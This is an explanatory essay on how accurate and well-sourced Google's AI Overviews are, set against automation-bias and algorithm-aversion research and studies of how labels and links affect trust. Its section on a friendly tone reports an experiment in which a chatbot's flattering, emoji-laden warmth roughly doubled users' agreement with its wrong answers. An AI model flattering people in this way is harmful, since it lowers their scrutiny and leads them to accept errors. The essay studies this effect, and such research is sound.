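For many everyday questions, AI answers replace a page of search results. Google puts its AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, above those results, so the new source and the old one appear on the same screen.

### From ranked links to written summaries

Early search engines returned a ranked list of pages and left people to open them and decide what to believe. Google later added featured snippets, boxes that quote a passage from a single page. In May 2024, it launched AI Overviews in the United States. For these, a version of Gemini, Google's language model, writes new text based on several pages and links to them. *The Rise of AI Search* (2026), which tested the same queries in 243 countries, found the summaries in 7 countries in 2024 and in 229 a year later. According to *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), AI Overviews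 now have 2.5 billion monthly users.

In *The dilemma of the direct answer* (2021), Potthast, Hagen and Stein trace the earlier part of this history, from engines that compiled sources to engines that recommended one source and extracted an answer from it. People seem to prefer direct answers, but Potthast, Hagen and Stein argue that the convenience has greater drawbacks for users and developers than they might expect. They call this trade-off the dilemma of the direct answer.

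One drawback of a single answer is that users no longer see where sources disagree. *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a New York Times article reprinted in the Star, describes an example from late 2025. Stephen Punwasi, a data analyst in Toronto, saw a news story that mentioned the death of the wrestler Hulk Hogan and asked Google when Hogan had died. The summary said there were no credible reports that Hogan was dead, but directly beneath it was a Daily Mail headline about the mystery surrounding his death. Punwasi could see the conflict because the links were still on the page, and he already had reason to doubt the summary.

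A list also shows who is making a claim. As a test, Thomas Germain, who co-hosts a BBC podcast, published a blog post that ranked him first in a hot-dog-eating championship he had made up. A day later, Google's summary named him first among technology journalists known for competitive eating. Anyone who found the post through a link would have seen Germain praising himself on his own website. In the summary, the same claim appeared to come from Google. In June 2026 a German court treated such statements as Google's own and held the company liable for false answers, as Bonk reported in *German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers* (2026).

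Finally, a list lets readers choose which sources to read. Someone looking up the Bob Marley Museum can skip the travel blog and open a newspaper's archive. When Google shows a summary, its system has already chosen the sources. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) found that 30% of the websites cited in summaries did not appear on the first page of results for the same query. Readers can still open the cited pages, but on a phone they may have to expand the summary to see any sources.

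Featured snippets had already weakened these advantages. *Providing Direct Answers in Search Results* (Wu, Sanderson and colleagues, 2020), an eye-tracking experiment, found that direct answers made people concentrate more on the top of the list. A snippet at least repeats one page's words, so a reader can tell whose claim it is, whereas an AI summary may combine several pages into a sentence that none of them contains.

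### How often the summaries are right

The New York Times asked Oumi, an AI start-up, to measure the accuracy of Google's AI Overviews. Oumi ran 4,326 searches using SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of short factual questions. Its software searched Google as a person would, took a screenshot of any summary and converted the image to text. GPT-5, an OpenAI model, then compared the text with the reference answer. The summaries were correct 85% of the time in October 2025, when they relied on Gemini 2, and 91% in February 2026, after Google switched to Gemini 3.

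Some of the remaining errors came from the web and others from the summary. None of the three pages behind the wrong year for the Bob Marley Museum settled the date. The Facebook post didn't mention it, the travel blog was vague, and Wikipedia gave both years. But when Oumi asked what year the cellist Yo-Yo Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame, the summary linked to the organisation's list, which includes Ma, but said there was no record of his induction. The Decoder describes a similar case in which Google found the right tourism website but took the wrong river from it.

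The distinction matters under a comparative standard. The museum pages could have misled a reader even without an AI Overview, but hardly anyone who opened the Hall of Fame's list would have concluded that Ma was not on it. Both errors count equally under an absolute standard and in the 91% figure.

Google rejected the study. A spokesperson told Ortiz, in *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem*, that the study used one AI to grade another, relied on an old benchmark full of errors, and did not reflect what people search for.

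The complaint about AI grading is the weakest of these when applied to accuracy, because checking whether a text gives the same year as an answer key is much easier than finding the year. Judging whether a web page supports a sentence is harder, and Oumi used its own model for that. *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) reports that people checked this model's verdicts on 25 accurate summaries and found almost no mistakes. That is reassuring, but 25 summaries are too few to rule out an error rate of several per cent.

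Mistakes in the answer key could matter more. If the key were wrong on 3% of questions and the summaries answered all of those correctly, their real error rate would be 6%, not 9%. Google prefers a corrected version of the benchmark that keeps about a quarter of the questions. Webb replies that Gemini models' scores on the two versions differ by no more than about three percentage points, which suggests that the faulty answers change the result only modestly.

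Google's objection that the questions are not typical is stronger. OpenAI's question writers kept a question only if at least one of the company's older models had got it wrong, which makes the set harder than everyday searches. Maarten Sap, who studies language models at Carnegie Mellon University, told Ortiz that this objection was "somewhat valid", though he also defended outside testing. But the writers also required each question to have a single undisputed answer that would not change over time. That rule excludes breaking news, such as Hogan's death, and disputed subjects, where a single answer leaves out the most. The selection could make the summaries look worse or better than they are in daily use.

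The figure also predates Gemini 3.5, which Google launched in May 2026. The Decoder notes that an earlier update, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had already cut the hallucination rate by 38 percentage points on a test of factual recall. Today's summaries are probably wrong less than 9% of the time on the same questions, but recall tests can't show how much less often, because the summaries draw on search results as well as the model's memory.

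### Whether the linked pages support the answer

The summaries became more accurate but less well grounded between the two rounds. The Times reported that 37% of correct answers were ungrounded in October and 56% in February. Webb's breakdown shows that these are percentages of all answers, not of correct ones, and that they cover only the 158 questions for which Oumi had usable summaries and citations in both rounds. The last row below is calculated from the others.

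| 158 questions asked in both rounds | Gemini 2 | Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 11% | 6% |
| Correct, with every claim supported | 52% | 38% |
| Correct, with at least one unsupported claim | 37% | 56% |
| Ungrounded, as a share of correct answers | 42% | 60% |

The rise remains after the correction, and it is so large that chance in a small sample is unlikely to explain it. Of the 1,609 Gemini 3 summaries Oumi checked, 39% were correct and fully supported, 52% were correct but included at least one unsupported claim, and 9% were wrong.

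Oumi's test of support was strict. It checked every claim in the summary, including details that nobody had asked for, against only the passages that Google's links pointed to. A claim supported elsewhere on the same page could therefore count as unsupported. A third of all claims failed this test.

Xu and colleagues checked claims against the full text of the cited pages and got a much lower figure. In March and April 2026 they ran 55,393 trending queries and divided the resulting summaries into 98,020 claims. An AI model compared each claim with the cited pages, and human reviewers agreed with 98 of the 100 verdicts they checked. The pages failed to support 11% of claims. No cited page mentioned 7.0% of the claims, a page contradicted 2.7%, and the pages disagreed with each other on 1.4%. The researchers could not read social media pages, which may have supported some of these claims. If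 those pages had supported all of these claims in the summaries that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5%.

Despite the difference between 33% and 11%, the two studies found similar shares of fully supported summaries. Xu and colleagues put the share at 42% and Oumi put it at 39%, although Oumi also required the answer to be correct. The shares are similar partly because the summaries that Xu and colleagues collected contained about 13 claims each, compared with three in Oumi's test, so each had more chances to include an unsupported one. A limit on the share of ungrounded summaries, unlike a limit on the share of ungrounded claims, would therefore push Google to write shorter summaries.

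An unsupported claim may still be true, as most of Oumi's ungrounded answers were, but it is harder to check. A reader who opens the link and doesn't find the claim can't tell whether the summary is wrong or just cites the wrong page.

### Tens of millions of errors an hour

The Times applied Oumi's error rate to the more than 5 trillion searches Google handles a year and concluded that the summaries give tens of millions of wrong answers every hour. Five trillion searches a year is about 571 million an hour, and at a 9% error rate, about 51 million of those would give wrong answers. The calculation assumes that every search produces a summary.

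Estimates of how many searches produce a summary vary widely. *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) recorded summaries on about 42% of searches by US volunteers in early 2026, which gives 22 million errors an hour at a 9% error rate. The Pew Research Center's *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) found them on 18% of searches in March 2025, which would give 9 million. Xu and colleagues got summaries for only 14% of the trending queries they ran, but for 65% of those phrased as questions. "Tens of millions" is therefore plausible for 2026 if the 9% error rate holds for ordinary searches. The error rate is less certain than the share of searches with summaries, because it comes from questions that OpenAI picked for being hard.

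Spread over 2.5 billion users, 22 million errors an hour comes to about six wrong answers per person each month, which sounds less alarming.

Critics often treat the total as the main objection. David Bader, a data scientist at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, told Ortiz that the scale should concern people more than the accuracy rate, and described the result as "misinformation operating at industrial scale". But search results also operate at that scale. If N searches an hour show a summary, the change in the number of false beliefs is

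N × (r₁ − r₀)

where r₁ is the residual error with the summary and r₀ is the residual error with the links alone. With summaries on 42% of searches, N is about 240 million. Suppose that people end up believing a wrong answer in 9% of searches with a summary. If the links alone would have misled them in 12%, the summaries prevent about 7 million false beliefs an hour. If the links would have misled them in 6%, the summaries add about 7 million. The count of 22 million errors is the same in both cases, so it can't show whether people are better or worse informed than before.

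Scale strengthens the case for asking Google to improve. Cutting the error rate by one percentage point would remove about 2.4 million wrong answers an hour, and one company can make that change, whereas nobody could get the same result by asking thousands of bloggers to check their dates. This supports a standard that tightens as the technology improves, like the one Evans and colleagues propose. Scale doesn't justify removing the summaries, because that would help only if people did better without them.

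### What people do without a summary

To find r₀, researchers need to know what people do when there is no summary. The Pew study used a month of browsing data from 900 US adults. They clicked on a search result in 8% of visits to pages with a summary and 15% of visits to pages without one. When there was a summary, they clicked on a source it cited in only 1% of visits. They ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to pages with a summary and 16% of visits to pages without one.

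These differences remained after Chapekis and colleagues allowed for the wording of the query and each person's habits. That doesn't show the summaries caused them, because the searches that produced summaries may have involved different kinds of questions. The researchers also collected the results pages in April, weeks after some of the searches, so some pages may not match what people saw.

Agarwal and Sen tested for cause in an experiment with 1,065 people, who installed a browser extension for two weeks. For 374 of them, chosen at random, the extension deleted every summary and moved the links up. Another 396 saw Google as usual. The rest were sent to Google's chatbot-style search, but so many of them dropped out that Agarwal and Sen treat those results as exploratory. Over 95% of people in the two main groups noticed no change or were unsure.

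| Searches that triggered a summary | Summary shown | Summary removed |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks on outside websites, per search | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Searches with no such click | 72% | 54% |

The two groups behaved alike on searches that would not have produced a summary, which is strong evidence that the summaries caused the difference. Almost all of the effect came from summaries at the very top of the page. In a later article, Agarwal and Sen give slightly larger estimates, with clicks down 39.8% and searches without a click up 34.5%.

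These results are usually discussed as evidence of publishers' lost traffic, but they also help to identify what the summaries replace. Even without a summary, people opened no outside website in 54% of searches, so they must have relied on the titles and short extracts in the list, searched again or given up. In the rest, they opened about 1.3 pages on average (0.61/0.46). Few of them can have compared several websites, so for most searches the alternative to a summary was a glance at the list or a visit to one page rather than a careful comparison of pages.

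People follow a cited source in only 1% of visits, so they will rarely discover by checking the source that it contradicts the summary or doesn't mention the claim. A glance can still reveal a conflict, as it did for Punwasi, so the click rate doesn't measure how often people notice errors.

Participants who lost the summaries reported that finding information was just as easy and the results were just as good. Agarwal and Sen conclude that the summaries take traffic from publishers without measurably improving users' experience. These reports are evidence against the claim that people would miss the summaries, but satisfaction is a poor measure of accuracy, because someone who gets the wrong year for a museum can be as satisfied as someone who gets the right one.

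### Comparing the summaries with links and snippets

If people mostly read the list of links or open one page, the quality of the top links matters most. Xu and colleagues compared the websites cited in AI Overviews with those on the first page of results, using credibility scores from 0 to 1 based on expert and public ratings. The cited websites averaged 0.73 and the first-page links 0.61. Half of the first-page links led to social media and similar platforms, compared with 14% of the sources cited in AI Overviews.

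Google's summaries draw on better sources than the first page of results as a whole, but on slightly worse ones than the links people are most likely to open. The top link averaged 0.78, compared with 0.74 for the summary's sources on the same queries, and the first three links were also slightly ahead. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, removing the summaries increased clicks most on these first three results. The gaps are small, and many websites have no score, but the result can reverse depending on which links the summary is assumed to replace.

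A credible website can still be wrong on a particular point, so it helps to compare the answers too. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) searched Google for 1,508 questions about baby care and pregnancy in April 2025. AI Overviews appeared for 84% of them and featured snippets for about a third. Google showed both for 322 questions, and the researchers compared those pairs by hand.

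About a third of the pairs were inconsistent. In 19%, the two answers gave different numbers, such as ages or durations. Another 12% differed on other points, such as how serious a risk was or when to ask a doctor first. Only 2% contradicted each other outright. Numbers differed most often on questions beginning with "when", at 57%. The examples included whether pregnant women can eat feta cheese and how they should sleep.

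When the summary and the snippet disagree, the summary might be correcting an outdated snippet or introducing a mistake, or both might reflect advice on which doctors differ. The one-third inconsistency rate is therefore not an error rate for either, but it does show that replacing one direct answer with another often changes what a parent reads. When both appear, the parent can at least see that the matter is not settled.

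The summaries did slightly better than the snippets on the qualities the audit could rank. Hu and colleagues rated 97% of summaries as highly relevant to the question, compared with 89% of snippets, and found advice to consult a health professional in 11% of summaries and 7% of snippets. The summaries would therefore pass a comparative test on medical cautions. They might still fail an absolute test, since nearly nine in ten contained no caution, but that depends on how many of the questions needed one, which Hu and colleagues acknowledge nobody has established.

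They also found 157 summaries that Google had generated but not shown to users. Of these, 16% had little relevance to the question, compared with about 1% of the visible ones. The hidden summaries also agreed with the snippet much less often, and many concerned abortion or vaccination. Google evidently withholds some of its weaker or more sensitive answers, much as a chatbot can decline to reply. Because Google can show only the links instead, it can raise the accuracy of the summaries people see without improving the model.

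### The missing comparison

None of these studies measured whether people end up with more correct answers when Google shows a summary. Oumi checked the summaries but not what people would have found without them. Agarwal and Sen observed people with and without summaries but reported clicks and satisfaction, not whether they got the right answer. A study to measure this would randomly assign people to answer the same questions with summaries or with links alone, and record what they believed afterwards. It would need to include both ordinary and hard questions, and count people who found no answer separately from those who believed a wrong one.

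Suppose that a correct summary raises the share of people who get the right answer by g percentage points, compared with links alone, and that a wrong summary lowers it by h points. If a share e of summaries is wrong, showing them increases the number of right answers when

(1 − e)g > eh

With an error rate of 9%, the summaries help overall if g is more than about a tenth of h. If a wrong summary took away 40 points, a correct one would have to add only about 4. That is a small gain, but the summaries could still fall short of it if they are mostly correct on easy questions that people would have answered from the links anyway. The harm could also be smaller than it looks, because the links may be misleading too on questions the summaries get wrong. Researchers therefore have to measure g on questions the summaries get right and h on questions they get wrong.

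The experiment in *Can You Tell Me?* (2026) assigned people with health questions to a plain list of ten links, a list with an AI summary, or a conversational assistant. People gave fewer correct answers when the summary was wrong, which matches earlier findings on featured snippets. This shows that wrong summaries do harm, but the overall effect of summaries also depends on how much correct ones help and how often each kind appears in real searches. Agarwal and Sen's extension already removes summaries at random from people's own searches. A future version could ask participants a few questions with known answers and compare how many each group gets right.

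## Automation bias, from simulated cockpits to chatbots

Psychologists were comparing people's accuracy with and without a machine's help long before chatbots existed. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had people fly a simulated aircraft, some with a computer that monitored the instruments and told them what to do. Airlines, hospitals and power plants were installing such aids to reduce human error, and the researchers suspected that the aids also caused a new kind of error.

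### The flight simulator

Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, appears to describe the same experiment and is the source for the procedure given here. Eighty students each sat at a screen divided into four parts. In one part, they used a joystick to keep a moving circle centred on a symbol for their aircraft, and this took most of their attention. In another, several gauges drifted up and down. When a gauge entered a red zone, the student had to press its button, or a reset button if three gauges were in the red at once. A third part showed a map on which the aircraft passed red and blue markers, and the student had to press a matching button for each one. Each student had to respond to 100 of these events over eight flights of about eight minutes each.

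For half of the students, the fourth part of the screen showed messages from an automated aid, which announced each event and named the button to press. The aid failed 12 times. Six times it showed nothing when an event occurred, and six times it gave an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted. The researchers told these students that the aid was imperfect but that the other instruments were always right, so they could catch every failure by checking the instruments.

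Skitka calls it an omission error when someone misses an event because the aid didn't flag it, and a commission error when someone follows the aid although it is wrong. Chatbots can cause both. A reader makes an omission error by missing a dangerous drug interaction that the chatbot left out, and a commission error by taking a wrong dose that it gave.

| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
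|---|---|---|
| Events missed, of the 6 the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | 3.92 | – |
| Correct responses, of the 88 events the aid got right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Correct responses, of all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed 41% of the unannounced events, compared with 3% for students without it. Those with the aid also followed 65% of the wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six.

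Overconfidence in the aid does not explain this. On average, the students thought its instructions were right 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. They still followed most of the wrong instructions, even though they had accurate gauges on the same screen. Students who felt that the aid relieved them of responsibility followed more of the wrong instructions.

Over all 100 events, the students with the aid did better than those without it, as the last row of the table shows. The aid's small benefit on many events outweighed the large harm it did on a few. Early accounts concentrated on its failures. The 1999 abstract reports that participants without the aid outperformed those with it, and Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) said the disparity should set off "alarm bells" about cockpit design.

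The aid met the condition given earlier for Google's summaries, (1 − e)g > eh, by a fairly small margin. It raised the share of correct responses by about 13 percentage points on events it got right, and lowered it by about 52 points on events it got wrong. At those rates, it would help overall if it failed on fewer than a fifth of events, and it failed on 12%. So an aid can cause severe automation bias and still pass a comparative test. This calculation counts every event equally, though, and in a real cockpit a single missed warning could matter more than dozens of correctly reported markers.

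In a second experiment, with 144 students, Skitka tried several remedies. A co-pilot who shared the monitoring made no difference, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to every instruction or telling students that they must verify each one. Teaching students about the two kinds of error cut the wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but it did not reduce the events they missed. Many chatbots display a standing reminder to check their answers, and the results for the prompts to verify suggest that such reminders may do little.

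### Why people check a reliable machine less

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments and explained them in terms of attention. Complacency, which here means poor monitoring of a machine, arises when people's manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. Using the joystick was one such manual task. Somebody who asks a chatbot for the date of an event while writing an email is in a similar position.

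Checking a machine that is nearly always right rarely reveals an error, so people gradually shift their attention to where it is more useful. The habit grows stronger the longer the machine goes without a visible failure. Experts are prone to it as well as beginners, and practice alone does not eliminate it. Experiments with automated aids suggest that some people who follow a wrong instruction never checked it, while others looked at the contradicting reading but discounted it or did not take it in.

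Some of this neglect is sensible. Suppose that checking an answer takes 1 unit of effort and catches 60% of errors, and that believing a wrong answer does as much harm as 20 units of wasted effort. Checking is then worthwhile when the error rate is above about 8.3%, or 1 ÷ (0.6 × 20). At an error rate of 10%, a well-informed user checks every answer and ends up believing 4 wrong ones per 100. If the AI's error rate falls to 8%, the same user stops checking and believes 8 wrong ones per 100. The user now believes twice as many wrong answers but is better off, because the average combined effort and harm per answer has fallen from 1.8 units to 1.6.

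This defence of the user fails when somebody else is harmed, such as a patient whose doctor stops checking. It also fails when users don't know the error rate or, like the students in the simulator, don't act on what they know.

Most people probably check less and less as an aid becomes more reliable, rather than stopping at a threshold. The figures in the next table are invented because the aid in Skitka's experiments was equally reliable for everyone who had it, so the results can't show how fast detection falls as reliability rises.

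| Error rate | Detection rate | Wrong and believed, per 100 answers | The same, if detection had stayed at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | 10 | 10 |
| 10% | 35% | 6.5 | 5 |
| 5% | 20% | 4 | 2.5 |

The AI makes 75% fewer errors than before, but its users hold only 60% fewer false beliefs. A company could truthfully advertise the 75% cut, even though the benefit to its users was smaller. To bring false beliefs down to 2.5 per 100, a regulator would have to require an error rate of about 3% rather than 5%, and an even lower rate if users became even less careful.

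### Checking a chatbot against the web

The students in the simulator could compare the aid with instruments that were always right. Chatbot users usually have to check answers against the web, which may contain the same mistake. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) tested whether easy access to other sources protects people from a chatbot's errors.

They gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, each with a chatbot's answer already on the page. For each participant, three of the chatbot's answers were right and three were wrong. Participants could click a button to see Google's results for the question, without an AI summary. They could also ask the chatbot follow-up questions or go to any other website or AI system. A browser extension recorded which pages they opened.

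The researchers chose questions on which sources conflict. One was which country has the most forest per person. The answer at the time was Suriname. French Guiana has more, but it is a French territory, not a country. Another question was which single man-eating animal has killed the most people. The right answer was a tigress, and the chatbot's wrong answer was a mosquito. For each wrong answer, the researchers used the most common misleading answer in the search results.

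Whether participants checked the chatbot's answers depended mostly on personal habit. Of the 199 participants, 82 opened ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 never opened one. About 59% never consulted another AI system, and 13% neither opened a page nor sent the chatbot a message. People who trusted chatbots were much less likely to look elsewhere. In written comments, 115 participants said they checked only under certain conditions, and many relied on a feeling that an answer sounded wrong. Yet participants were no more likely to look elsewhere when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right.

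They did open websites more often when they thought a question was too hard for a chatbot. This suspicion helped them reject wrong answers but also led them to reject right ones, and on balance it slightly lowered their accuracy. Trust raised their accuracy when the chatbot was right and lowered it when the chatbot was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

The split between habitual checkers and people who never check is a problem for any standard that uses an average detection rate. Suppose an AI is wrong 10% of the time, half of its users catch 60% of the errors, and the other half catch none. The average user believes 7 wrong answers per 100. If everyone would have believed 8 using links, the AI passes a comparative test. But the checkers believe 4 and the others believe 10, so half of the users are worse off than with links. For people who never notice an error, the residual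 error equals the error rate, so a limit on that rate protects them in a way that a favourable average does not.

#### Other websites and other AI systems

Opening a greater number of ordinary websites did not predict higher accuracy. Yazan and colleagues suggest that participants had become attached to the chatbot's answer, which they saw first, and took a single page that agreed with it as confirmation. They also cite earlier experiments in which searching online made people more likely to believe false news articles. A simpler explanation is that they chose questions for which the search results contained the same mistakes that the chatbot repeated. Searching would probably help more with questions that most websites get right.

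Consulting other AI systems predicted higher accuracy, and Yazan and colleagues recommend it as a way to check an answer, but their results give that advice limited support. The link was clear when the chatbot was right but not when it was wrong, so consulting a second AI seems to have reassured people about right answers more than it helped them catch wrong ones. Participants who generally consulted more AI pages were also more accurate, but they did no better on the questions where they consulted more than usual. People who habitually turn to a second AI may simply be better at this kind of task.

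Familiarity with the technology may help. Participants who knew terms such as "hallucination" and "token" did better when the chatbot was wrong, although they did not check more often. They may have been better at judging what they found. That fits Skitka's finding that teaching students about typical errors worked better than ordering them to verify.

#### A friendly tone

Half of the participants were given a warm chatbot, which began with "Amazing question!", used emojis and offered to discuss the topic further. Its answers had the same content as the neutral chatbot's. The warm tone roughly doubled the odds that a participant would agree with a wrong answer, and only seven people mentioned the tone when they explained how they had decided.

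Yazan and colleagues treat this as a hidden cause of overreliance, but the evidence is mixed. Warmth did not significantly reduce accuracy on the questions the chatbot got wrong, perhaps because some of the people it swayed would otherwise have picked a different wrong option. It also raised agreement with right answers by almost as much as with wrong ones, though that effect just missed statistical significance. This is consistent with a friendly tone making people more inclined to accept any answer. If so, it would do the most harm in chatbots that make the most errors.

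Every group in the experiment had a chatbot, so we can't tell whether these people would have done better with search results alone. But the experiment does show that putting a search button beside an answer is not enough to make people catch its errors.

### Doctors given wrong advice

Doctors have more knowledge and stronger reasons to be careful than participants in online experiments, who earn small sums for answering questions they may not care about. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT alongside ordinary medical references. For half of the physicians, the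 researchers inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT.

The physicians who received sound advice named the right diagnosis as their first choice in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those who received some flawed advice. Their average scores on a broader measure of reasoning quality were 84.9% and 73.3%, respectively. The chatbot's errors affected the doctors' diagnoses even though they had received training and were free to ignore its advice.

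Because only half of the recommendations were flawed, the averages understate the effect of each error. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases with sound advice, the second group chose the right diagnosis in about 62% of the cases with flawed advice, a drop of nearly 29 percentage points. That is a large effect, though the doctors still often reached the right diagnosis despite the bad advice. If each error did the same damage in practice and the AI erred in 5% of cases, doctors would make about 1.4 fewer correct diagnoses per 100 cases. The damage per error might be greater, however, if doctors who rarely saw errors were less alert to them.

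The physicians in the comparison group also had ChatGPT's help, so the trial compares bad advice with good advice rather than with no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, describes a study that comes closer to comparing bad advice with none. In simulated diagnoses by 223 health professionals, correct AI advice made a right decision far more likely, while incorrect advice lowered accuracy below the baseline. The review also reports that people defer to an AI more when its output is harder to check.

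Experience gives some protection against automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust in the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%, so even they were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. Members of the public who ask a chatbot about their symptoms have far less knowledge to fall back on.

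### Algorithm aversion

People also make the opposite mistake. In experiments published in 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey asked participants to forecast outcomes such as how well business students would do on their course. A statistical model forecast the same outcomes with smaller errors on average. Some participants first saw the model's forecasts and how far off they had been. Everyone then chose whether their bonus should depend on the model's forecasts or on a person's, usually their own.

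Participants who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it, even when they had also seen it beat the human forecaster. They lost confidence in the model more quickly than in a person who had made the same mistake. Dietvorst and his colleagues called this algorithm aversion. One explanation is that people expect machines to be nearly perfect but regard human error as normal, so they hold the model to a stricter standard. Participants who reasoned this way gave up money, because the model's forecasts, though imperfect, were still more accurate than the person's.

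The two tendencies arise in different conditions. The forecasters learned each outcome, so they saw every error before making a single decision about whether to use the model at all. The students in the simulator made many quick decisions while busy with something else, and they could tell a wrong instruction from a right one only by checking the gauges. People are therefore more likely to rely too much on a machine when its errors are hidden, and to abandon it once they have seen it fail.

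Chatbots create both conditions. Users are rarely told that a factual answer, such as a museum date given to a traveller, was wrong, so most factual errors leave their trust intact. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, the accuracy of the chatbot's first answer had no significant effect on how often participants agreed with it overall, as one would expect if few of them could tell whether it was right. But some errors are obvious, and a user who has been embarrassed by one may avoid the system even for questions it handles well. The errors that drive people away need not be the ones that do the most harm. If a company removed only the obvious errors, it would keep its users' trust but leave the errors they can't see.

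### What underreliance costs

Distrust measurably reduces accuracy when the machine is better than the person. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases with or without a language model. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the unaided physicians, so the physicians who used it gained little of the improvement it could have given them. Distrust may not be the only reason, since they may also have asked the model worse questions than the researchers did.

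An August 2026 essay in JAMA, a leading medical journal, argues that where AI consistently outperforms people, it also does better alone than when people work with it, according to Medical Economics. A person who overrules such a system will catch some of its errors but reject more of its right answers, so human checking lowers overall accuracy.

This becomes more likely as AI improves. Suppose an AI is right 95% of the time, and a warning raises the share of its errors that users notice from 10% to 50%. The warning prevents 2 false beliefs per 100 answers. If it also makes users reject an extra 5% of the right answers, and they then go without an answer, they lose 4.75 true beliefs. The warning does more good than harm only if a false belief is at least 2.4 times as bad as the loss of a true one, which is clearly so for a drug dose but doubtful for the year a museum opened. If the AI were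 right only 80% of the time, the same warning would prevent 8 false beliefs and lose 4 true ones, so it would be worth showing even for the museum.

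## How presentation changes trust in the same information

A warning can change how people receive an answer, and so can the answer's layout, tone and sources. *The Rise of AI Search* contrasts choosing from a list of links with reading one answer "delivered in one voice", and warns that the change could reduce scrutiny. If people do trust a single fluent answer more than a list, they will miss more of its errors, and an AI will have to be more accurate than the links to leave them equally well informed.

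The effect of presentation on trust is hard to test because AI answers differ from a list of links in several ways at once. They carry an AI label, often read like conversation, usually cite sources and save the reader effort. Each difference could raise or lower trust on its own.

### The same text with and without an AI label

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, tested the effect of the label alone. They ran an experiment with 4,927 US adults in March and April 2024, using a design and analysis they had registered in advance. Everyone read answers to the same nine queries, including how often adults need vaccines and whether more gun control would lead to more or less crime. All the answers came from Google's AI-written summaries.

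Li and Aral randomly assigned each participant to one of six groups. One group saw the text laid out as an AI answer, without links. Another saw the same words laid out as a featured snippet, and the researchers falsely told them that AI had not written it. The other four groups each saw the AI answer with a different extra feature: links to sources, coloured highlighting of uncertain claims, an explanation of how AI search works, or a figure for how many users had found such answers helpful.

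After each answer, participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that it was accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy. Li and Aral reversed the score for bias and averaged the five ratings. They also asked whether participants would share the answer with a friend interested in the topic.

| Difference from the plain AI answer, in points on a 7-point scale | Trust | Willingness to share |
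|---|---|---|
| Same text presented as ordinary search | +0.04 | +0.14 |
| AI answer with links to sources | +0.09 | +0.12 |
| AI answer with an explanation of AI search | −0.01 | +0.01 |

On average, people trusted the text slightly less when they thought AI had written it, but the difference was tiny and may be due to chance. The main analysis treated all 44,343 ratings as independent, although each participant gave nine. As a check, Li and Aral randomly reshuffled the group assignments 500 times, and about 27% of the shuffles produced a difference in trust at least as large as the one observed. The difference in willingness to share passed this check. The AI label therefore seems to make people slightly less willing to share an answer, but to have little effect on how much they trust it.

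The label clearly lowered trust on only one of the nine topics, government policy to fight inflation. The answer on that topic was wrong because it included measures against deflation, such as cutting taxes. People's extra caution was justified in this case, but one topic is too little evidence to conclude that a label helps them notice errors.

The label's effect also depended on the reader. People with a college degree, people who had worked in technology and frequent AI users trusted the AI-labelled text more than others did. Li and Aral ran the experiment shortly before Google launched AI Overviews in the United States, when about a third of their participants had never used AI search. Any distrust caused by unfamiliarity has probably weakened since.

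These results are evidence against holding AI answers to a stricter standard because of the label alone, since people did not defer to the text just because it was labeled as AI-written. They don't show whether a single answer has more authority than a list, because both groups read the same fluent text in a single block.

### Links that raise trust whether or not they work

Adding links raised trust by about twice as much as removing the AI label, and this result passed the reshuffling check. Li and Aral also tested whether the links had to work and be relevant. For each participant in the group with links, they picked three of seven answers at random and replaced one link in each with a broken or irrelevant one. Trust fell by 0.02 points, indistinguishable from no change. Allowing for sampling error, the true loss was probably no more than about 0.05 points, or roughly half of what the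 links had added.

In this test, a few bad links reduced trust in an AI answer only slightly, probably because few people opened them. Participants who had links made only about one extra click for every three answers. The test was mild, because the other links in each answer still worked. Five of the seven replacement links were dead, and the other two led to pages on the wrong subject. The result does not show that people would accept an answer whose sources were all invented.

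The inflation answer is more worrying. Google's summary cited an article called "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation", whose title revealed the mistake. Participants who saw the answer with its links still trusted it more than those who saw it without them.

Links raised trust most among people without a college degree and people who had never worked in technology. These groups were more suspicious of AI to begin with, so links may make the people least equipped to check the sources less cautious.

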